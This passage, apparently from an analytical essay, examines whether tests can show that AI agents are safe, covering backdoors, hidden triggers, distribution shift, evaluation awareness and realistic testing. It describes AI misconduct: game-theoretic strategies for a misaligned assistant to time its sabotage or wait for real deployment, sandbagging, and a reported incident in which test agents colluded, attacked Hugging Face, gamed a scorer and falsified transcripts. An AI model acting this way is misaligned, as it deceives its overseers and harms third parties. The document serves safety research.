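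With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the unsafe model has a deployment risk of at least 10% if the safe model never causes harm.

| Random tests | Chance that no test contains a trigger | Lower bound on the average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.009 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.000001 |

After 1,000 clean tests, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3% for situations like the tests. But triggers are 1,000 times as common in use as in the tests, which raises the bound to 300%, so the tests don't limit the failure rate in use. The problem mostly disappears by 30,000 tests. However, the testers don't know $\varepsilon$, so they can't tell which row of the table applies to them. If $\varepsilon$ were one in a billion, even the 100,000 tests in the last row would almost certainly miss every trigger.

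### Testers who search for the trigger

Real testers do not pick inputs at random. They try something, look at the result and decide what to try next. Srivastava gives a bound for these adaptive testers as well, but it is much weaker:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With the same numbers and 1,000 tests, it comes to about 0.00002, a thousandth of the bound for random tests. (One version of the paper's abstract gives $\delta L/16$ for adaptive testers, but the theorem and its proof have $\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$.)

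Srivastava scatters the triggers without any pattern to defeat a clever search. A hash function, a formula whose results look random, assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the input is a trigger if its number is below $\varepsilon$. Any input the tester picks has probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger. But users also meet a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, so the hidden switch adds only $\varepsilon L$ to the deployment risk.

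A trigger can be far more common in use than in testing if it follows a pattern, as snow does in a snowy region. Testers who suspect the pattern can then test for it. Srivastava remarks that, in this analysis, a large gap between $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ arises only when the environment of use contains information that the testers lack, and uses cryptography to construct such a case.

The construction uses a trapdoor function $f$, which is easy to calculate forwards but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the model misbehaves when $f(y) = x$. In the tests both parts are random, so 128-bit parts match about once in $10^{38}$ tries. In use, somebody who holds the key works out a matching $y$ for every $x$, so every input triggers the misbehaviour. No tester with feasible computing power can do noticeably better than guess whether the model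 is safe. This relies on the standard but unproven assumption that trapdoor functions exist.

The argument also assumes that the testers cannot calculate $f$ themselves. If they could, they would find a trigger by choosing any $y$ and calculating $x = f(y)$. The trigger is hard to find mainly because this information is secret, so the mathematics of trapdoors is not strictly necessary. A long random password, known to the users but not the testers, would be just as hard to find for anyone who sees only inputs and outputs. Testers can also lack the trigger without anyone hiding it from them, since nobody who tests a model this year can show it next year's news.

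### Backdoors that nobody can find

A password stored inside a model is no use against a tester who can read the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor, a secret way of changing the model's answer, even from this tester. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants for advice on which digits of their application to alter so that the model approves it.

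Their most general method uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature with the public key alone. The company adds a signature checker to the model, which treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the model's decision. Because the model contains only the public key, even somebody who reads all of its code cannot feasibly find an input on which it would decide differently without the checker. This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, which is a basic assumption of cryptography.

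Someone reading the code might still notice the signature checker. The other main result removes this clue, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. The malicious trainer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as assumed, no feasible computation can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. Developers of modern models normally start with random weights and then adjust all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor could survive that.

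These results are about somebody who plants a trigger deliberately. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether ordinary training on tampered data could also hide one. The attacker influences the model only through the labels on training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as normal. If training on these examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise them by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn.

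In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together. Both learned the rule when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was a key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. This suggests that a model is unlikely to pick up a cryptographic lock by accident from its data. That offers testers limited reassurance, because Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger to learn from, and testers who have never seen the trigger do not.

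Whether a defence exists depends on what kinds of system are possible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who can read the whole model and must decide whether one input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, because if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles and defence would be impossible, which is the two-model problem again. With a random trigger, an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size.

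It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum like a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three additions is random, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer for $x$ and $y$ specifically. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, and repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

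The bridge assumption here is about the task rather than the program. It is that the user can break any addition question into random ones. The paper proves similar results for other tasks, including those whose true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. But nobody can break "tidy up this customer's database" into random questions this way.

### Worst cases and likely cases

A lower bound of this sort means that for every way of testing, at least one system in some class would defeat it. It doesn't show how common such systems are in the class, or how likely a developer is to build one.

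The two-model argument shows that clean tests do not change the odds between a safe system and its unsafe copy. Suppose an engineer starts out 60% confident that the coding agent is safe, gives a 39% chance to faults that the tests would certainly reveal, and gives a 1% chance to an unsafe copy that the tests could never expose. Clean tests rule out the 39%, so the engineer should now be 98.4% confident that the agent is safe and put 1.6% on the unsafe copy. The tests have greatly increased the engineer's confidence, but the odds between the safe agent and the copy are still 60 to 1, and more tests of the same kind will not reduce the 1.6%. If the engineer had started with odds of 60 million to 1, the theorem would still hold, but the unsafe copy would hardly be worth worrying about.

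When a hostile company may have trained the model, it is sensible to plan for the worst case, because the company can choose it. An honest developer's training process, by contrast, is not searching for the system that would best deceive the testers. Srivastava says that the bounds come from constructed worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models have a hidden switch. Estimating how likely such a switch is requires evidence about how trained models behave.

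## Do trained models behave arbitrarily outside their data?

The argument from the unsafe copy applies equally to kettles, bridges and medicines, yet people successfully predict what these will do in new conditions. A sceptic can fairly ask why the argument should count against tests of AI systems.

### An old problem about prediction

The philosopher David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century. Bread has nourished people so far, but we can suppose without contradiction that it will stop doing so tomorrow, so logic alone cannot justify expecting it to continue. Arguing that such expectations have usually come true is circular, because it assumes that what worked in the past will work in the future.

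In the 1950s Nelson Goodman added that even people who trust experience have to decide which pattern to extend. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The unsafe copy is grue-like because it is safe wherever the tests can reach and destructive everywhere else.

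The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show that no method of prediction beats any other on new cases when results are averaged equally over everything that could happen. Suppose an agent can meet only 20 situations, and it either passes or fails in each. Testers have tried 15 and seen no failure. The other five could turn out in $2^5 = 32$ ways. If the testers treat all 32 as equally likely, they should expect the agent to fail in half of the untested situations. They should expect the same if it had failed all 15 tests.

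But this result depends entirely on the averaging, which treats each situation as a separate coin toss, so that testing a system in one situation would provide no information about any other. Nobody believes this about everyday objects such as kettles, and it can't be true of most of the data that machine-learning systems handle, since they often predict new cases well.

The sceptic is right that every prediction needs a bridge assumption, but some bridge assumptions are better supported than others. The one about kettles is supported by physics and a very long record. Goodman himself favoured "green" over "grue" because "green" has a long record in successful predictions and "grue" has none. The record for AI agents is much shorter, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether trained models usually carry their behaviour over to new situations in the green way or the grue way.

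### Two domains that look alike

Machine-learning researchers call a source of data, such as one hospital or one user's email, a domain. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that gets labelled examples from an old domain and unlabelled examples from a new one, and has to predict the labels of the new examples. For instance, a spam filter trained on some people's marked emails may have to sort someone else's.

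An earlier result limits how much worse a rule $h$ can do in the new domain:

$$|\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h) - \text{error}_{\text{old}}(h)| \le d + \lambda.$$

Here $d$ measures how different the inputs look in the two domains, and $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single rule of the kind under consideration can make across both domains. If $d$ and $\lambda$ are both small, a rule that works in the old domain will work in the new one.

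Many researchers had relied on another assumption, covariate shift, under which an input has the same label in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues proved that it can't replace either of the other two conditions. In their simplest example, the old domain contains only the odd-numbered points along a line, all labelled 0, and the new domain only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. If the points are packed closely enough, the two domains look almost the same, so $d$ is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no point appears in both domains, so none has two labels. Yet a learner that has seen only the old labels will get nearly all the new ones wrong.

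The learner cannot infer the labels from the unlabelled points in the new domain, because those points would look the same if their labels were 0. Whatever it predicts, its error rates under the two possible labellings add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them. This is the two-model argument with labels in place of policies.

By carefully comparing test logs with customers' logs, the coding agent's developers can show that $d$ is small, but not that $\lambda$ is small, because the logs record what customers ask for without recording what the agent should do in response. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where unlabelled examples from the new domain provably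 help.

Ben-David and colleagues say that learning across domains clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines, and that some relationship between the domains must explain why. They wanted assumptions that an expert in the field could judge, that mathematicians could state precisely, and that were strong enough to give a guarantee. They had the impression that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three requirements.

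### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a finished model's accuracy on a new domain is, in general, no easier than training a good model for that domain. Even somebody with unlimited labelled data from the old domain and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one can identify an arbitrary model's new accuracy only if their assumptions also determine how the new labels depend on the inputs. Anyone who knows this dependence could also work out the best possible predictor.

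A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose a program reads scans and reports disease whenever a scan is dark. At the first hospital, half the patients are ill. Scans are dark for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the program is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, 84% of scans are dark, and nobody has yet checked who is ill.

One explanation is that the disease is more common at the second hospital but looks the same on a scan as before. Then 90% of the patients there must be ill, and the program is right 88% of the time. Another explanation is that the second hospital selects more people with dark scans, but a dark scan is as likely to indicate disease as before. Then the program is right only 77% of the time. The unlabelled scans are identical in both cases, so no number of them can show whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

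Garg and colleagues nevertheless built a method that often works. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The predicted error rate on new cases is the share of them that fall below the same threshold. In their experiments, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They add that, like every method, it must fail on some kinds of shift.

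*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten prediction methods, including this one, on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods did well when the new data were old images with artificial damage, such as added noise, but they generally failed on natural changes, such as a different camera location or a different mix of people. Earlier researchers had mostly checked their methods on artificial changes, so the field had overestimated how well it could predict.

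### Accuracy that carries over

These results are compatible with trained models behaving far better than the worst case, and in 2021 it looked as though they did. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy in its training domain with its accuracy in a new one. When they rescaled both accuracies and plotted one against the other, the models often lay along a straight line. For 1,060 models that sorted small photographs into ten categories, accuracy in the original domain accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set. For 162 models that classified satellite images, the figure was 98.4% when the new images came from later years.

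Models usually did worse in the new domain, but by a predictable amount. Simple methods from decades ago fell on the same line as modern neural networks when performance in the new domain was plotted against performance in the original one, and training a model for longer moved it along that line. The theoretical bounds are consistent with this pattern but don't predict it.

There were exceptions even in 2021. In one task, models had to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. The hospitals differed largely in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

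The line also has limited use in safety testing. Drawing it requires measurements of several models in the new domain. If other companies had published failure rates for a dozen agents with live databases, the developers in the running example could place their own agent on the line using its ordinary test score. Without those measurements, they have the score but can't draw the line. Even a prediction accurate to within one percentage point would not help show that a failure rate is below 0.1%.

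### Where the line breaks

A model may learn a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in its training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model trained on them could classify any animal on grass as a cow. Engineers encounter Goodman's problem here because "cow" and "animal on grass" fit the photographs about equally well.

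Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that averages had hidden cases where higher accuracy in the old domain meant lower accuracy in the new one. This should sometimes happen if models often learn such shortcuts, but researchers had taken the straight lines as a sign that it was rare. The team trained 1,800 models to tell whether chest X-rays showed any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000, so models that did better on the old X-rays tended to do worse on most of the new ones. The average hid this because those models did much better on the remaining images.

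Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with another, to guard against the possibility that a search through 71,433 images would find a subset with a negative correlation by chance. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images showed almost no correlation. The result varies a good deal between datasets. In one where models trained on photographs and paintings had to recognise sketches, only about 250 of 3,929 images formed a subset with a negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that the straight line is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the published version they say that it can be.

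*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and attributes the line to the choice of datasets. Most popular datasets contain no change that would make a shortcut lower accuracy, so they can't be used to tell whether a model relies on one. This is a good criticism of those datasets as tests for shortcuts, but a weaker one of the line as a description of ordinary changes, since many real changes may be equally harmless. It is hard for a developer to know beforehand which kind of change the next customer will bring.

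The answer also depends on what one measures. *ControlledShifts* (2026) tested models that predict how road users will move. Every trained model performed much better overall than a naive reference model but lost more of its performance when conditions changed. The model with the most accurate predicted paths did worse than the naive one on collision rate, the measure a safety engineer would care about most. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that rankings of models that interpret satellite images were broadly unstable once the tests moved beyond clean data.

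Language models have shown some of the clearest regularities, at least in their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* reports simple formulas that predict a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another, and they still worked well at 20 times the computing budget used to fit them. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between losses depended on the training data and the way the model splits text into tokens, while the model's size and architecture mattered little. A developer who trains a bigger model on the same data therefore has more reason to expect the relationship to hold than one who changes the data. Loss is also an average over a huge amount of text, so an agent that deletes a database once in 100,000 tasks could have almost the same loss as one that never does.

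### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models extra training on a narrow task, writing code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect isn't limited to code or to one model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes it after training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of the model's answers that were misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended, rose from 0% to 40.7%.

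A control experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests that the models learn more than the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same insecure code appeared as material for a security course. The paper proposes that, before any extra training, the model's activations contain a small set of directions associated with a kind of bad character, and that the narrow training pushes the model along them. Blocking those directions throughout the training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no extra training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

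*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) agrees that the effect appears across model families and sizes, but calls its cause contested. It also cites work in which using a different judge or cut-off to score the same answers substantially changed the measured rate. A figure such as 40.7% is therefore best read as a rough indication that the effect is large.

Emergent misalignment is evidence against arbitrary behaviour, even though people failed to predict it and it is often taken as proof that models are unpredictable. If a model's behaviour in each kind of situation were independent, as in the no-free-lunch calculation, training it on bad financial advice would affect nothing else. Instead, the training changed behaviour across very different situations at once. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage was uneven across questions, but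 that activations recorded before the narrow training could predict the scores on particular questions after it.

This affects how seriously to take the unsafe copy. When training makes a model worse, the harm seems to spread to other situations, where tests can find it. If 40.7% of a model's answers to some set of questions are misaligned, asking ten such questions will produce at least one misaligned answer more than 99% of the time. So a developer has some reason to think that tests would expose a model with a badly distorted character.

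This spillover is not guaranteed. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request, and those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. Ordinary training can therefore produce something close to the unsafe copy if the training data distinguish the right situations. Betley and colleagues built that distinction into the data deliberately. An agent that practises only in sandboxes could conceivably learn a similar distinction by accident, though these experiments don't show that it would.

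Topic is a poor measure of which situations are near enough to assume similar behaviour. A developer who adds some coding examples to the training data and then retests only coding can miss changes in behaviour on other topics. These experiments compare a model before and after training, while the smoothness assumption compares one model's behaviour in two situations, so they don't give a value for the constant in that assumption. They do show that two situations can seem unrelated to a person and still be closely linked inside the model.

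### Close variants

One can also test the assumption more directly by changing a question slightly and checking whether the answer is still right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

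The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family of questions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could answer every family correctly at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Some weaker models were far less consistent, with the lowest scoring 18.6%.

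Chance alone could cause a drop of this size, so the drop doesn't show that tiny changes in a question produce wildly different behaviour. A model that is right 97% of the time on every variant, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. Such a model is perfectly smooth, since its failure probability is the same for every variant. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models get easy questions wrong in general.

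The exam does show that one pass doesn't prove a situation is safe. A single clean run can't distinguish a failure probability of 0 from one of 3%, and any smoothness bound that starts from that run has the same uncertainty. If the coding agent's 3,000 episodes were 3,000 different tasks, each run once, the developers would have a fairly good estimate of its average failure rate but would know very little about its failure rate on any particular task.

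A model can fail because it behaves similarly in similar situations. *BoardSafety* (2026) asked models whether operations on electronic circuit boards were safe, and included pairs of nearly identical operations with values close to a limit. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, was right about 69% of all cases but judged both operations correctly in only 4 of 15 such pairs. Results from one small model on 15 pairs are weak evidence about the best current systems, but the coding agent could plausibly make the same mistake. A command that clears a test database and one that clears the live copy may differ only in an address. If the agent treats the two commands alike, its behaviour is smooth, but it will destroy the customer's data.

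## What do tests show if they must be harmless and can be recognised?

A coding agent that cannot tell a test database from a live one may wipe both. A more capable agent could tell them apart, but its test results would be no more reassuring, because it might behave well only in tests. The unsafe copy in the two-model argument was a mathematical construction that an honest developer had little reason to expect. But if an agent can recognise tests and has something to gain by passing them, the developer does have reason to expect that it will behave worse outside them.

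### Dangerous or uninformative

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues warned that developers may build AI systems that nobody can test safely. The article concerns long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects far into the future. Its argument starts with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to obtain as much reward as possible. People control the reward and could withhold it, so a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to take that control away from them if it gets the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues argue that other long-term planning agents also have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, since people could interfere with almost any long-term goal.

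To find out whether an agent would act on this incentive, a tester must give it either a real opportunity to escape human control or a fake one. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it and cause the disaster the tester wanted to prevent. If it is fake and the agent can tell, the agent has good reason to behave well and wait for a real one, so the test is uninformative. CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes the same dilemma in its summary *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024).

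Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which could be false. The first is that the agent has a long-term goal that conflicts with human control. Reinforcement learning may instead produce a model with habits that happened to earn reward in training. The second is that the agent recognises fake opportunities nearly every time, since a single slip could expose it. The third is that the tester can observe only behaviour. If the tester could read the agent's intentions from its internal workings, a fake opportunity might be enough.

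A separate difficulty with the proposal is deciding which agents are "sufficiently capable". An agent that completes a hard task has shown that it can, but one that fails may be deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. A regulator could therefore use tests to show that an agent is over the limit, but not that it is under it. Limits on computing power avoid this problem. However, *Position* (2025), which proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, argues that computing scale is a poor measure of risk when an agent's abilities come mainly from computation at the time of use.

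### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Testers have to limit the harm an agent can do, but limiting it as much in deployment would make the agent useless. Some researchers call this difference between testing and deployment the safe-to-dangerous shift. The coding agent's developers could test it on an exact copy of a customer's database, but deleting the copy would hurt nobody. To work for the customer, the agent needs permission to change real records, which also lets it destroy them. The developers could remove this remaining difference only by testing on the live database, which would mean deploying the agent.

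Tests can still be informative despite the shift. If the copy and the original look identical to the agent at every step, it will behave the same way with both, whatever happens to the customer. Problems arise when the agent can observe traces of the difference, and a long task gives it many chances to look for them.

The agent also does not have to distinguish tests from real use in every case. It could behave well whenever it is unsure and do harm only in situations that could not be tests. Developers might run thousands of tests before a release that leads to millions of uses. To prevent this behaviour, they would have to make sure that every one of those uses could pass for a test.

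The shift between harmless tests and real use is largest for the most dangerous agents, which are the ones people most need to test. A harmless test of an agent with an administrator's password leaves out more than a harmless test of an assistant that can only read files, because the agent can do more damage.

### A game between tester and agent

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out when tests still help. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if the company catches no sabotage, releases the assistant for 10,000 uses. The assistant is either aligned and aims to write secure code, or misaligned and would like to slip in security holes. Before testing, the company considers the two equally likely.

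If a misaligned assistant sabotaged a random 1% of its work, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000, so clean tests would be almost conclusive. But a strategic assistant would choose its own rate of sabotage. Suppose that it cannot tell tests from use, remembers nothing between tasks, and gains 1 for each act of sabotage after release and nothing otherwise. If it sabotages a share $p$ of its tasks and has to pass $n$ tests first, its expected gain is

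$$10{,}000\,p\,(1-p)^n.$$

This is largest at $p = 1/(n+1)$, or one task in 1,001. The assistant would then have a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passed, it would commit about ten acts of sabotage after release. Passing the tests would reduce the company's probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%.

Running 10,000 tests would leave the company's chance of catching the assistant at about 63%, because the assistant would respond by sabotaging less often. But the expected number of sabotaged outputs after release would fall from ten to one, so the extra tests would still be worth running as a deterrent.

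If some uses are unmistakably real, however, the assistant can behave perfectly until it meets one, and no test will catch it. The table compares the cases. Its last row assumes that one use in 100 is unmistakably real and that no test can be recognised as a test.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance that 1,000 tests catch it | Acts of sabotage in 10,000 uses, if released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotages a fixed 1% of tasks | over 99.99% | 100 |
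| Never recognises a test | 63% | 10 |
| Always recognises a test | 0% | 10,000 |
| Recognises one real use in 100 | 0% | 100 |

With these payoffs, waiting is the assistant's best strategy once unmistakable uses make up more than $1/(n+1)$ of the total, or about 0.1% for $n = 1{,}000$ tests. More tests lower this threshold, so adding them can lead a misaligned assistant to wait, which is the only strategy the tests cannot detect.

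Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results from such a simple model as results about real systems. The results depend heavily on the payoffs. If the assistant gained even a thousandth as much from a harmless use as from a sabotaged one, its best strategy when it could not recognise tests would be never to sabotage. The company in the game also notices every security hole in its tests, whereas real testers miss some kinds, which a misaligned assistant could introduce freely.

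The problem can arise without an agent that reasons about strategy. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking their replication rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast except in those episodes. This required no planning, because selection favoured whatever passed the checks. Training a model against recognisable tests could similarly produce something like the unsafe copy, without any intention to deceive.

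### How often models recognise tests

To measure whether a model can tell tests from real use, which is called evaluation awareness, researchers need records of both. The developer of a model already in service has them. For an unreleased model, the safe-to-dangerous shift is again an obstacle, because any "real use" that researchers allow must be harmless. That makes it another test, and a capable model could correctly identify both sets of records as tests. An untrusted model might also sort the records badly on purpose. Researchers can instead look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning or internal activations, but they again need records from real use to check whether these signs are reliable.

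Williams and colleagues could compare tests with ordinary use for GPT-5.2 because OpenAI had already released it. They gave complete records of the model's work to separate copies of it and asked whether each record came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of about 300,000 real conversations. The tests, some public and some private, measured both what the model could do and whether it would misbehave.

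This is very good recognition, but not good enough for the simplest kind of deception. In one private test with 360 records, the detector mistook about four for real use, so a model that misbehaved whenever it reached that verdict would have exposed itself about four times. To be safe, it would have to misbehave only when its evidence was strongest, like the waiting assistant in the game. A yes-or-no label does not show how often real use provides evidence that strong. The detector also had an advantage over a model in the middle of a task, because it saw the whole record at once.

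A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. On tests that tempt a model to cheat for a higher score, the detector identified every record as a test, but GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was evaluating its alignment in 1.2% of them. It did so in 26.8% of records from tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations. A developer who counts only such remarks could badly underestimate how many tests the model can recognise.

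The problem seems to be getting worse with more recent models. On November 17, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two new models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two Astra models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that developers are losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone don't fully support this, because a model can become better at recognising tests without behaving any differently in them. But if monitors become worse at reading a model's reasoning, the signs of awareness they find will be a less reliable measure of how often the model recognises a test.

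### A test that did real harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

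On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared service for installing software. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they began working together to fool the program that scored them. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

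The incident is strong evidence for the "dangerous" half of the dilemma, because the test was supposed to be harmless and its designers were wrong about what the agents could reach. It is much weaker evidence for the incentive that Cohen and colleagues describe, because these agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control for good. They misbehaved because they knew a scorer would judge them, rather than waiting for a real opportunity.

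The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure, which is doubtful when the system under test can edit its own record.

The researchers spent only six days investigating at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers wrote that it had made no important removals beyond those they marked. OpenAI published the findings of its own investigation on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

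Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent further escapes. Stricter isolation would still make tests safer, but it would also make them less like real use, because customers want agents that can install software, reach the internet and work together.

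### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic tried this with Petri, a tool that tests a model in many invented scenarios, with another model playing the users and software it deals with. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes. Researchers rewrote the scenarios to be more plausible, and a classifier rejected unrealistic messages before they reached the model under test. On Claude models, the rate of evaluation awareness fell by a median of 47.3% with both changes, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the rewriting alone. These are relative reductions, so with both changes a model that had recognised 20% of the scenarios as tests might still recognise about 10%.

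These figures include only cases where a model wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic expected unspoken recognition to fall as well but had no concrete evidence of how much. The researchers revised the scenarios until models remarked on them less often, so a scenario could pass either because it was convincing or because the model recognised it without saying so.

Tests also have to keep some unrealistic features. A test of whether a model would abuse unusual authority has to give it that authority, even if this makes the test easier to recognise. When the researchers made the opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous, some models missed them. A model can therefore do better on a more realistic test without being any safer.

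Replaying real conversations comes closer to real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real ChatGPT conversations, and the detector labelled 5.1% of the results as tests, about the same as for real traffic. However, a chat reply does little outside the conversation, so the safe-to-dangerous shift is already small.

Coding agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and live services. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harms that Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast, so they had another model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original code, records of earlier responses and read-only network services, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulation as the real run 49.5% of the time. Perfect imitation would give 50%. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

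That impressive result shows only that GPT-5.4 could not tell the difference when it read the finished runs. A more capable agent that was actively investigating its surroundings might do better. The record of the original conversation also becomes less useful to the simulator as the new model departs from what the old one did. The simulator's responses are therefore least realistic when the new model tries something the old one never tried, which is the behaviour a safety tester most wants to see.

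### Using people to bound what a model could notice

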